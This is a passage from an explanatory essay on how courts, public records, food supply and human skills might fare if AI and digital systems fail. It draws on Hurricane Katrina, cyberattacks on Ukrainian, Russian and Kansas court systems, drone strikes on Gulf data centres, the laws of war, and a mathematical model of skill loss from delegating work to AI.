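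Lack of money then prolonged the crisis. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, the office that defended poor people had relied almost entirely on fees attached to traffic fines. With no fines coming in, it soon lost three-quarters of its lawyers. The police budget fell from $124 million in 2005 to $100 million in 2006. Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that a government short of money can lose the ability to apply the law. The courts failed more completely than the police, which is surprising given the usual story about riots.

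The system also failed to charge many suspects in time. Louisiana law requires prosecutors to charge people arrested for serious crimes within 60 days or release them. In 2006, about 3,000 defendants went free because prosecutors missed the deadline, compared with around 180 in each of 2003 and 2004. Roman and colleagues report that prosecutors and police blamed each other for dropped cases, as they had before the storm.

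Many officials worked hard to restore the courts. In the first hours, Catherine Kimball, a state supreme court justice, began looking for judges from every affected court, according to the ABA Journal's *Picking Up the Pieces*. A magistrate held bail hearings in a bus station. Volunteer lawyers went from prison to prison listing who was there, and at one point found New Orleans prisoners in 41 places. Three months after the storm, judges were hearing everything from traffic tickets to homicides in an unheated jail basement, the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported. It took until June 2006 for the main criminal court to partly reopen, and another four months for all its sections to be working.

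Garrett and Tetlow blame years of neglect before the hurricane for the crisis, which they note lasted long after the system should have recovered. Hurricanes still regularly disrupt Louisiana's criminal courts and delay trials, according to Cerise (2025) in *Hell Comes with High Water*.

If AI failed, a justice system that relied on software to manage its prisoner records could lose track of whom it was holding and why, as New Orleans did, even without flooded courthouses or water-damaged evidence. The New Orleans case suggests that people who could not afford a lawyer would suffer first, and that this could happen without disorder in the streets.

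### What British food experts expect

Food shortages are the most obvious way for a long failure to cause unrest. In *Scoping Potential Routes to UK Civil Unrest via the Food System*, Jones, Bridle and colleagues (2023) asked 58 British specialists how likely this was. They defined civil unrest as violence that injures more than 30,000 people in the UK in one year, roughly one person in 2,000. They set this threshold at about ten times the injury rate of the 2011 London riots.

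Of the experts, 59% put the chance of such unrest in the next ten years below 20%, 38% put it between 20% and 50%, and 3% put it higher. About a third thought it more likely than not in the next fifty years. More than 80% expected any unrest within ten years to come from a problem with distributing food, rather than too little food in the country. Each expert could pick up to three causes for such a distribution problem. Extreme weather was the most common choice, while about a fifth chose a breakdown of the electricity supply and about a fifth chose "computer virus, rogue AI or similar".

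Jones and colleagues first asked experts how likely unrest was from any cause. They then told the experts to imagine that unrest had happened and to choose which of two food problems had contributed, with no option to say that food had played no part, so the percentages do not measure the risk of food riots. The definition of unrest is also loose, because it includes injuries from crime. Police in England and Wales already record several hundred thousand violent crimes with injury every year, so the experts must have guessed that the question meant something beyond ordinary violence.

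The participants knew a lot about food, climate and farming, but the researchers did not specifically recruit people who study riots or policing. Participants included Tim Lang, who has long warned that British food supplies are fragile. Some were recruited by personal recommendation, which can bring in people with similar views, and the survey took place in 2023, soon after the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine. The British government's own risk register put the likelihood of public disorder at 1 to 5%, though it did not use the same definition. Jones and colleagues say that their results are not predictions. The survey is more useful as a list of causes to investigate, but that list grouped "rogue AI" with ordinary computer viruses, so it doesn't show how many experts were worried about AI.

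### A longer failure

None of these cases was a nationwide failure that lasted for months without outside help. New Orleans came closest in duration, but most residents had left for places where services still worked. More than 1,600 federal law enforcement officers were in the city by the end of the first week, and most of the officials Roman and colleagues interviewed thought order could not have returned without federal help. Venezuela's blackout covered most of the country but lasted only days, and the rest of the world still had power. Spain restarted its grid with electricity from France and Morocco.

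A longer failure could be worse in ways these events barely show. Police officers who work unpaid for a week may not do so for three months. Hungry people have more to gain by stealing than the looters of 1977 did, and a government that keeps promising food it can't deliver will lose their trust. If AI systems handled both food distribution and police dispatch, one fault could cause a food shortage and weaken the police response to it.

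On the other hand, people would have more time to organise. They could set up neighbourhood patrols and agree on rules for sharing food, although a patrol that answers to no court may treat outsiders brutally. Long shortages need not cause riots. Jones and colleagues point out that the British public accepted rationing during the world wars, and they consider fair shares essential to avoiding unrest. But wartime Britain had a working government to print ration books, punish cheats and keep food moving, and nobody knows how long people would go on sharing without one. Even on St Croix, where residents had no idea when help would come, American troops arrived within days.

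## Can courts and public records survive a war on the systems they run on?

Hurricane Katrina flooded the evidence rooms of New Orleans. Many governments have since moved their records onto computers, which an enemy can attack from a distance. In the past three years, hackers have shut down Ukraine's state registers, the Russian courts' filing system and most of the court computers in Kansas, and Iranian drones have damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf. These failures show what happens when courts and registries lose their software. None began in an AI system, so the lessons apply to AI only to the extent that courts come to rely on it in the same way.

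### What a court needs

Suppose a widow wants to sell the house her husband left her, and his brother claims to own it. She has to prove who she is, that she was married, and that her husband owned the house. The court needs the will, the papers each side has filed, a way to summon the brother, and a judge and lawyers who can work out how the law applies. If she wins, a registrar has to record her as the owner, and bailiffs may have to remove the brother. Without the records or the bailiffs, she still has a right to the house but will struggle to prove or enforce it.

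Many court and public records are now digital. Ukraine's Ministry of Justice manages around 60 databases, including records of births, marriages, wills, property, companies, debts and prisoners, according to The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack*. In Kansas, lawyers file documents electronically and clerks keep the history of each case in a shared system. A court can survive a stoppage better than a power station can, because a judge can hear witnesses and write a ruling without electricity, but she can't work out who owns a house without records.

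In legal work, AI is used mainly for research, summaries and drafting. In guidance first issued in 2023, the senior judges of England and Wales let judges use it to summarise long texts or do administrative work. They advise against relying on it for legal research, and hold each judge responsible for anything issued in that judge's name. The European Union's AI Act classes tools that help judges research the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk, and its drafters wrote that the final decision must remain a human activity. A court that follows such rules uses AI without depending on it, so losing the AI would only slow its judges down.

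### Could lawyers forget the law?

In 2023, a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers misplaced their trust, since they could have looked the cases up. The opposing lawyers did, and could not find them. A court has a safeguard that a waterworks lacks, because an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. But if both sides and the judge relied on the same model, they could all miss an error it made, which would be a common-mode failure.

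The greater risk is probably that junior lawyers will fail to learn. They learn by finding cases, reading them and drafting documents for a senior colleague to correct, and AI can now do much of this. The experiments on pupils and programmers suggest that beginners who hand their work to AI learn less, but they did not test lawyers. In countries that appoint judges after a long career as lawyers, the effect would take decades to reach judges, since a judge appointed in 2050 may have trained in 2020.

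Lawyers have an advantage over the engineers who had to reinvent the warhead material Fogbank, because legislators and judges write down the law and judges usually give their reasons. A newcomer can therefore learn a good deal from the books, as long as somebody has kept them. Running a hearing or judging whether a witness is lying relies more on tacit knowledge, but AI has barely entered that part of the work, so for now a court is more likely to lose its records than its skills.

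### A month without Ukraine's registers

On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack took down the registers of Ukraine's Ministry of Justice. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia, and The Record reports that investigators suspected hackers from Russian military intelligence. According to *Ukraine*, a note by the international law firm Baker McKenzie, nobody could buy, sell or take a long lease on property because the register of property rights was unavailable.

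Stopping all sales delayed transactions but protected buyers from fraud. Buyers and sellers could still have signed a contract on paper, but a buyer relies on the register to find out whether the seller owns the flat and whether a bank has a claim on it. If a dishonest owner had sold the same flat to two people during the outage, a court would later have had to decide which of them had lost their money.

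Some legal work continued on paper. Notaries in Ukraine handle wills and inheritances as well as witnessing signatures. The justice ministry restored their registers first and said that everything notaries had done in the meantime would be recorded within five business days, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine's Justice Ministry restores first three registers after Russian cyberattack*. From 4 January, people could again register births and marriages online. The company register was fully working by 10 January (Volokita, 2025, *Ukraine's Ministry of Justice restores all key services of main state register*). The property register returned with the other critical registers on 20 January, 32 days after the attack.

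Glavnoe, a Ukrainian news site, lists the registers of bankruptcies, debt enforcement, and convicts and detainees among the last to return. In New Orleans, missing papers kept people in prison past the end of their sentences, and losing the register of detainees for a month could have done the same in Ukraine if prisons had kept no files of their own. As of 20 January, notaries still had only limited access to some registers, and according to 112.ua the ministry had yet to reconnect the tax, migration, pension and border authorities, which all draw on its data.

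The outage also delayed claims against Russia. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, an international body in The Hague, collects claims for losses caused by the invasion. Much of the evidence is in Ukrainian databases, so the Register had to stop accepting new claims, as it announced in *Register's Claims Data Unaffected by Recent Cyberattack in Ukraine* (2024). Its staff kept reviewing the claims they already had.

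Ukraine's justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, said the country had lost none of its data, according to Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact*. She had an obvious reason to reassure people, but the registers did come back with their contents, which would have been hard to fake. A few altered entries would be much harder to spot than a missing database, and an owner might not discover for years that somebody else is now listed in the register.

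### Courts in Russia and Kansas

Two months earlier, Russian courts had permanently lost records. On 7 October 2024, a pro-Ukrainian group called BO Team attacked Pravosudiye ("justice"), the system that most Russian courts use for case management and electronic filing. Court websites, email and internal communications went down for a month. The attack also erased nearly 89 million court files, about a third of the archive, according to The Record's *Attack claimed by pro-Ukraine hackers reportedly erases a third of Russian court*. The figure comes from Russian state auditors, who had little reason to exaggerate an enemy's success. The auditors also found that nobody had checked the security of the system's websites since 2015, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian hacker attack on Russian judicial system in 2024*.

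The lost files were copies of court decisions in a central database. If the court that gave a judgment still has it on paper, the winner can still prove what the court decided, though lawyers searching the database for similar cases will no longer find it. If the central copy was the only one, the winner may have to persuade a bailiff to enforce the judgment without a copy of it.

The Kansas courts offer a peacetime comparison. Early on 12 October 2023, criminals linked to a Russia-based ransomware group broke into the courts' computers, and officials shut down electronic filing and case management across the state, according to Chief Justice Luckert (2024) in *Judicial Branch Systems Returning From Cyberattack Stronger*. Newsday reported that courts in 104 counties went back to paper. Kayla Clark, a legal aid lawyer, told a reporter that she was filing everything by fax and could not look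 up her clients' case histories (ABA Journal, *Cyberattack bedevils Kansas courts, requiring them to 'go analog'*). People seeking protection from abuse or stalking could not request court orders online until December, and even a short delay could be dangerous for those who could not get to a courthouse.

Paper kept the courts going but left them with a second job, because clerks later had to type in everything they had received. If an outage lasts T weeks, and clerks can afterwards handle a fraction c more than the normal flow of documents, they need

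T / c

weeks to catch up. District courts began to regain their case system in December 2023 and finished the backlog in May 2024, so about two months of outage took roughly five months to clear. That would fit a c of around 0.4. It is only a rough figure, because lawyers went on filing on paper for some weeks after the system returned. At the same rate, the clerks would need two and a half years to catch up after an outage of one year.

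In the meantime, the records were incomplete and sometimes misleading. Kansas Judicial Branch's *Judicial branch reaches another milestone* warned that fines people had paid during the outage might not appear in the system. The appeal courts were the last to resume electronic filing, in July 2024. KSHB reported that Chief Justice Luckert told legislators a full recovery would cost $2.6 million.

The attack spared only one Kansas county, Johnson County, the most populous, which still ran its own system and was due to join the shared one the following year. In Russia, too, the Moscow courts' websites kept working because they were on a separate domain, according to Ukrinform's *Websites of Russian courts, Judicial Department down*. Yet the shared system also helped Kansas to recover. *Kansas district courts finish working through backlog*, from the Kansas Judicial Branch, explains that about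 a dozen clerks from several districts worked through other courts' backlogs, which nobody could have done when each district had its own software. A state that wants both benefits could share one system but keep a separate, simpler one to switch to if the first fails.

Both wartime repairs took more than twice as long as officials had first suggested. Ukraine's ministry expected to need about two weeks, according to The Kyiv Independent. A leaked Russian document gave the earliest recovery date as 18 October, less than two weeks after the attack. Anyone planning a manual fallback for a court should probably allow for repairs taking longer than first estimated.

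These attacks delayed legal services and, in Russia, destroyed records, but they did not stop the law from functioning. Kansas clerks and Ukrainian notaries could still do valid legal work on paper, and both governments had the money, staff and time to enter it into their systems later. A court that had run entirely on software for thirty years might have no clerks who knew how to work on paper. To protect sealed records after a hack of the US federal courts' electronic files, several courts ordered lawyers to submit them all as hard copies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Actor’s Hack of Court System Risks Law Enforcement Data*.

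### Drone strikes on data centres

Hackers had left most of the machinery in Ukraine and Kansas intact, but military strikes in the Gulf damaged data centres. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states that host American bases. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, confirmed that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that another had landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. Reuters called the strike in the UAE the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

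AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, each with one or more data centres. A customer who keeps copies in two zones can keep operating if one fails. After one zone in Bahrain was damaged in March, AWS advised customers to move their work elsewhere, and most did. In April, a second zone failed and the whole region went offline, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report carried by The Times of Israel. The zones protected customers against a fire or a power cut, but they were all within reach of the same drones.

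In September, AWS stopped trying to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company admitting that the damage exceeded what its backups could withstand. AWS did not name the customers who lost data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the losses included public records. That is a real possibility, because some Bahraini government systems went down in a worldwide cloud failure in October 2025, according to Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority's *iGA Addresses Global Cloud Outage* (2025).

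The known effects were modest. People in the UAE had trouble using banking and food-delivery apps. Most customers moved during the several weeks between the first strike and the loss of the Bahrain region. They would not have had that time if an enemy had hit every zone on the first night.

### Records kept abroad

A government can protect its records from missiles by keeping copies in another country, as Ukraine did. Ukrainian law kept government data out of commercial clouds until parliament changed it about a week before Russia invaded in February 2022. Officials then copied population, tax and property records to data centres abroad, partly on suitcase-sized storage devices that AWS sent through Poland. In June 2022 Microsoft, which provided some of the storage free of charge, reported that an early Russian cruise missile had targeted a government data centre, and that Ukraine had kept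 its services running by moving them to the cloud. Both companies sell cloud services and so had a commercial interest in this account, but the records did survive years of missile attacks.

The copies abroad did not keep the justice ministry's registers online in December 2024. Hackers can attack foreign servers remotely, and if the same administrator's password works on the original and the backup, they can erase both. To reopen a register, a government needs the software, the encryption keys, a working connection and staff who have practised the move to the backup, as well as the data.

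Estonia arranged its copies in peacetime, under a 2017 agreement with Luxembourg. A data centre there holds duplicates of ten important Estonian databases, including the land register, the population register and the courts' electronic files. Estonia calls this a data embassy because Luxembourg's authorities may not enter or search the servers without permission, much as police may not enter an embassy. Raab-Gray and Marelli, who both work for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), discuss its similar agreement with Luxembourg in *Inviolability in the digital era* (2025). These legal protections restrict the host country but do not stop an enemy's hackers.

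Estonia also has a way to detect altered records. A computer turns each record into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone changes a single letter. In a simple version, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ),

where H is the function that makes the fingerprint. If an intruder alters an entry from 2019, every later fingerprint changes too, and officials can see this by comparing the latest one with a copy they keep elsewhere. The comparison reveals that somebody has tampered with the register, but officials need an untouched copy to find out what it said before. Estonia uses a more elaborate form of this method for several state registers.

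Estonia has never had to run the country from Luxembourg, so it is unknown whether its officials could do so after an invasion, with some of them dead or in hiding and others in exile. A copy of the records in Luxembourg could preserve a family's claim to its house until somebody was able to enforce it, but could not put the family back in the house.

### What an army may attack

Governments have tried for more than a century to limit what armies may destroy. Many of the current rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined it, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that its main rules on targets also bind them as customary law.

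The treaty gives special protection to objects that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock, drinking-water installations and irrigation works. An army may not attack, destroy or render them useless to deny civilians food or water. The words "render useless" seem to cover a hacker who disables a waterworks' controller without breaking a pipe. The ban has exceptions, such as for supplies that only soldiers use. Courts and land registers are not on the list, because people can live without them for a while.

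Everything else is either a civilian object, which an army may not target, or a military objective, which it may. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software would qualify, but one that keeps only the personnel files of park rangers would not. An attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

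Iranian state television said the strikes were meant to identify what role the data centres played in supporting the enemy. If that was the real reason, Iran reversed the order the law requires, since an attacker has to establish a target's military role before firing. The American military buys cloud services from Amazon, but Just Security found no public evidence that it or any other military was using these data centres, and concludes that nobody can judge the strikes' legality from what is known. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), however, calls them likely war crimes against a civilian population.

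Suppose that a data centre has 1,000 servers. An army uses 50 of them, and the rest hold hospital files, bank accounts and a land register. The whole building may become a target. The attacker must still consider whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. According to Just Security, the United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian parts of such a building if the military part cannot be hit separately, so in that case they would not count damage to the 950 civilian servers. The ICRC holds that an attacker must count it.

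Lawyers also disagree about which indirect harms an attacker must consider. Foreseeable deaths among patients count if a strike cuts off medical services, but mere inconvenience does not. It is unsettled whether the loss of a computer system counts when nobody is hurt, so a month without courts could count for very little. An attacker may also not know what a data centre is used for, because cloud companies keep such information secret. If forty towns ran their waterworks from one building, a commander who ordered a strike on it might not know that it would cut off their water.

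Governments must also take feasible steps to protect their own civilians from the effects of attacks, for instance by keeping military data out of buildings that serve hospitals and banks. South Korea has a separate data centre for its armed forces, but Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it computing power it could not get from state-owned centres. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) asks states to separate military from civilian systems where they can, and reports that digital operations in recent wars have disabled government services, including courts. Separation is the most practical of these protections because it does not rely on the enemy to weigh civilian harm fairly, though the armies that most want commercial AI have the least reason to move off commercial clouds.

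### Is a deleted record a destroyed object?

Burning down a civilian land registry destroys a civilian object, but lawyers disagree about whether a hacker who erases the same records and leaves the computers unharmed has destroyed anything that the laws of war protect.

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts interpretations of the law into two groups. On a restrictive reading, an operation is an "attack" only if it causes physical harm, and data is generally not an "object". On an expansive reading, making a system stop working can be an attack, and essential civilian data is protected. The definition of an attack matters because many targeting rules apply only to attacks. Even on the restrictive reading, armies must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, but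 this duty is much vaguer than the targeting rules.

The restrictive reading follows the ordinary meaning of "object" as something people can see and touch. It also avoids an awkward result, since if all civilian data were protected, deleting a single propaganda post might be unlawful. Mačák (2015) argued instead that data should count as an object because people can alter and destroy it. A compromise is to protect only data essential to civilians, though states would have to agree on which data qualifies.

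States are far from agreeing on whether data counts as an object under the law of war. Denmark holds that it generally does not, while Costa Rica considers civilian data a civilian object, according to law-of-war scholar Schmitt (2024). France protects the content of data, such as the text of a court file, but judges an attack on program code by its effect on the equipment. Biggio and Kastelic report that only 36 states had published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations by the end of 2025, and 32 of those covered the law of war.

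The operations against Ukraine and Russia raise different parts of this dispute. Ukraine says it lost no data, so its complaint would rest on the loss of a working system. In Russia, hackers deleted court files, so the question is whether those files were objects. If the hackers belonged to no army, the law of war may still bind them, but only if they acted in connection with the conflict. The first operation froze Ukraine's property market for a month and the second erased a third of a Russian court archive, but on the restrictive reading neither was an attack unless it also caused physical harm.

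This gap in the law existed before the wars exposed it. Schmitt proposes that states get around it by promising not to use cyber operations to disrupt essential civilian services, whatever infrastructure or data those services depend on. Such a promise could cover both the Ukrainian registers and the Russian archive if states counted them as essential, and nobody would first have to settle what counts as an object. It would bind only the states that made it, so it would not have protected Kansas, where the attackers were criminals.

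## Would the loss be permanent?

A copy of a land register kept abroad is useful only to people who still know how to run a registry. Likewise, a surviving waterworks or food distribution centre is of little use if nobody knows how to run it. The Finnish accountants and the American weapons programme recovered their lost skills, but they could draw on outside experts or a wealthy government. A whole society that had forgotten how to run its essential services might take far longer to recover, or might never recover.

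### A model of forgetting

Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han, engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, argue in *The enrichment paradox* that such a loss could be practically irreversible. Their model follows two quantities over time. H is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence). D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Capability changes at the rate

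dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part of the formula is learning, and α sets its speed. It includes the factor (1 − D) because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. It also includes (H + ε), because people learn faster if they already know something, and (1 − H), because they learn more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number ε, usually 0.01, represents what education can teach people who have no ability. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation.

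Delegation changes at the rate

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D).

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The last term, with strength δ, is the social pressure to delegate because others do.

Suppose the operators of the imaginary waterworks have a capability of 0.8 and the AI has 0.9. The operators let the AI set more of the doses, so they practise less. If they delegate enough, their capability falls to 0.75, the AI's advantage grows, and they delegate still more. If they delegate little at first, practice may instead improve their skills until they overtake the AI and need it less.

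For any K below 1, the model therefore has two stable outcomes. People either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and can do nothing themselves. The starting point determines which outcome they reach. The paper's title refers to an older result in ecology, in which a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey, much as better AI can destabilise human skill in this model.

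### A threshold at 0.85?

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with K at 50 levels between 0.50 and 0.99 and 50 runs at each level. When K was below 0.80, average capability ended above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, at 0.162 when K was 0.90 and at 0.045 when K was 0.95. They call 0.85 the critical threshold because capability fell most steeply near it. With other settings, the threshold was between about 0.82 and 0.92.

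In the equations, full capability remains a stable outcome until K reaches 1. The paper attributes the simulation's earlier collapse, at K = 0.85, to random variation that pushes some people over the boundary between the two outcomes.

A calculation that the paper doesn't make shows how that boundary moves. Leave out social pressure (δ = 0), treat ε as negligible, and suppose that people are exactly as capable as the AI, so that H = K. Delegation is then momentarily steady. Capability is also steady if learning balances forgetting, which happens when

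D = α(1 − K) / (α(1 − K) + β).

People whose capability equals the AI's (K) fall below it and slide into dependence if they delegate more than D, but recover if they delegate less. When people learn and forget at the same rate (α = β), this tipping point is 33% delegation for K = 0.5 and 9% for K = 0.9. Better AI therefore makes it easier to become dependent, but the tipping point falls gradually, with no sudden change at K = 0.85.

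The figure of 0.85 also depends partly on how skilled people are assumed to be when AI arrives. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, so any AI above 0.8 starts out better than most of them. According to the paper's supplement, people who start at 0.95 and delegate 2% keep almost all their capability at every K below 1. The general idea of a tipping point is more robust than the number, but it still depends on the form of the equations.

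In the simulation, people keep more skill if the AI sometimes fails, because each failure forces them to practise. With K at 0.9, average capability ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346, 2.7 times as much, if it is unavailable in a quarter of time steps. But the model leaves out the harm from the failures themselves. A waterworks whose controller was down a quarter of the time would do a lot of harm while its operators were learning.

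Required practice provides the same benefit without the surprise. If people must do 20% of their tasks without AI, capability ends at 0.305 instead of 0.159, which is 92% higher but still less than a third of full competence. In the simulation, people must do 40% of their tasks without AI to bring capability above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient.

Park and colleagues also consider the objection that people will use the time AI saves to become better at something else. In a version with two skills, this works while the AI is good at only one of them, and people's total capability ends slightly higher than it would have been without AI. Once the AI is good at both, people lose both skills.

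### How long would relearning take?

The claim that the loss would be irreversible rests on how slowly people learn when they know almost nothing. Park, Kim and Han estimate that recovery from zero takes about 1/(αε) time steps, where α is the learning rate. With ε at 0.01 and α at 0.05, the learning rate used in their simulations, this is 2,000 steps. They conclude that a society that had delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover.

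This estimate treats learning as if it stayed at its initial pace, but in the model people learn faster as they learn more. If delegation ends completely (D = 0), the first equation can be solved exactly. The time needed to go from no capability to half of full capability is

t = ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / (α(1 + ε)),

which comes to about 4.6/α when ε is 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.05, that is 92 steps instead of 2,000. This solution is not in the paper, but a different part of *The enrichment paradox* gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same ε, which is much closer to 92 than to 2,000.

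The simulation does not fix the length of a step, so we can't tell how long 92 steps would take. The society would recover half its capability in under two years if a step is a week, but would need most of a century if a step is a year. Better teaching would shorten the recovery. The paper recommends using training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε at 0.1, and at that level the same formula gives about 2.3/α, or half the time.

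People also have to stop delegating, and the equations do not guarantee this even if the AI breaks down. Suppose K falls to zero when almost everybody is delegating and has almost no skill left. Social pressure still pushes D upwards, so people keep handing their work to a machine that can no longer do it. This could describe the first few days of an outage, when everyone waits for the system to return, but it poorly describes a town that has been without water for a month. In the model, the loss is therefore irreversible only if learning is very slow or people continue to delegate.

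If the AI never fails, people could plausibly keep depending on it for centuries, because they would have no pressing reason to relearn the skills they had lost. The skills would stay lost for as long as the AI lasted, but essential services such as the water supply would keep running.

The paper supports its claim with a biological comparison. The bacterium *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome over some 200 million years because its host provides what the missing genes once did. It can't get those genes back. A society that has lost a skill may still have books about it, the old machines, and neighbours who can teach it, but the bacterium has no equivalent of these.

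### School tests and AI benchmarks

The evidence for the model is weaker than its close fit to the data suggests. For each of four studies of skill loss, including those of the Polish endoscopists and Bastani's pupils, the researchers chose the forgetting rate β that reproduced a single figure for decline. Fitting one unknown to one number always gives a perfect match, as they acknowledge. They also say that the rates differ by a factor of about 25 between fields, but this compares a rate per session with a rate per month.

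The main test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The share of people using the internet in each country stands in for its level of delegation. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Fitting a separate straight line for each country accounts for 98.1% but needs 30 adjustable numbers, and the model does better on a standard measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers.

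A percentage that high is unsurprising, because countries' scores differ far more from one another than they change over two decades. A model that starts each country at roughly the right level will therefore account for most of the variation. Internet use is also a poor measure of how much pupils delegate. A pupil with a phone may use it to watch lessons, play games or copy answers, and the data end before many pupils had access to systems such as ChatGPT. The average score in richer countries fell by 28 points over the period, and 17 of those points were lost after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues reply that scores were already falling before the pandemic and fell more steeply where internet use was higher, but they accept that this does not establish a cause.

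The PISA fit also gives a learning rate, α = 0.013, that makes no sense for people. If the fit counts time in years, 4.6/α means that recovering half of full capability from nothing would take about 350 years. Yet on the model's own scale, the average 15-year-old in 2003 had a mathematics capability of 0.64 after about ten years of school. The fitted α may describe how slowly national averages change, but we can't use it to estimate how long people need to learn a subject.

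The researchers compared today's AI with the threshold by dividing AI systems' scores in four tests (general knowledge, programming, medicine and law) by those of human experts, capping each ratio at 1. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, just over the threshold, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. A reanalysis of GPT-4's result in the American bar exam for lawyers lowers GPT-4's average to 0.83, just under the threshold.

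In the model, K is the AI's ability to do the work people might delegate, but a medical exam tests only part of a doctor's work, and a high score doesn't mean hospitals will let the AI treat patients. A calculator would also have a K close to 1. The paper explains that calculators are safe because they replace only about 1% of people's mental tasks, but neither equation includes this "scope". If benchmark ratios did measure K, the simulation would predict that people in these fields will lose over 90% of their capability. It gives no timescale, so the model can't be tested by whether this has happened yet.

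Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that the evidence so far supports their forgetting rates, but not the threshold or the irreversibility of the loss. They propose testing whether skill drops suddenly as AI improves, and whether people fail to recover it after AI is removed. In an early, small-scale test of recovery, endoscopists in Norway who stopped using AI showed no lasting loss, but they had used it too briefly to become dependent on it.

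### What "permanent" has to mean

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that failing to recover by a given date does not show that a loss is permanent, since a society may recover after a hundred years of failure. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would remain closed. To recover, people need only regain the capacities required for what the paper calls a viable human future. They do not have to rebuild today's institutions or technology.

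Writers often confuse three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which the survivors can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future. In the third, people may be healthy and prosperous. A society that delegates everything to AI that never breaks down would risk this outcome, but it would occur only if people also permanently lost any realistic way to take back control.

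In simplified notation, the total risk of a permanent loss is

P(loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(loss without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% and Q were 95%, the first part would be 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates of their own. The formula is useful because it shows how much evidence is missing even if every earlier link in the argument about collapse is sound. The attacks, outages and forgotten skills in the documented cases bear mainly on the chance of a catastrophe and tell us much less about Q.

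A low estimate of Q may only reflect how little anyone knows, so it is not evidence that the loss would be permanent either. We also cannot treat the ways of recovering as independent. A government that has lost its communications may be unable to contain a failure or organise the rebuilding, so the same damage can make a catastrophe more likely and recovery less likely.

### Past collapses

Societies have often collapsed and recovered, but few of these cases resemble the loss of AI. The philosopher William MacAskill discusses several in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which the video channel A Happier World has summarised. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took two centuries to return to its earlier level. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged 90% of its buildings, but some trains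 and water pumps were running again within days, and the city's population had recovered within a decade.

People still knew how to do essential work after both disasters. The plague killed farmers, masons and priests, but most trades still had masters who could teach apprentices. Hiroshima could draw on engineers and materials from the rest of Japan. These cases show that people can rebuild after terrible losses when skills survive, but the worry about AI is that people would survive without those skills.

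Rome took much longer to recover. It was the first city with more than a million people, and it declined sharply in the fifth century, shortly before the western empire fell. Its population did not pass its old peak until the 1930s. But Rome was only one city, and it had lost the empire that fed it. Roman government continued in the east, and larger cities grew elsewhere long before Rome recovered.

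Historians also use "collapse" for something narrower than losing the ability to provide essential goods. Roman, in *Theories and Models*, cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's political and social complexity. By this definition, an empire that breaks up into small kingdoms has collapsed, even if its farmers still know how to grow wheat and hardly notice the change.

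The more relevant cases are those in which people lost a skill while examples of its product were still around them. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from global catastrophes, mentions two. People in the Torres Islands, part of Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations and were left stranded. And after Rome fell, people mostly stopped building in concrete until the nineteenth century, although the Pantheon was still standing. She suggests that modern societies are safer because they have books, but the Roman architect Vitruvius had described how to make concrete in a book that survived the Middle Ages. Having instructions was not enough to bring the skill back, perhaps because builders lacked the right volcanic ash, the money for large projects or any need for them.

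### Could survivors rebuild industry?

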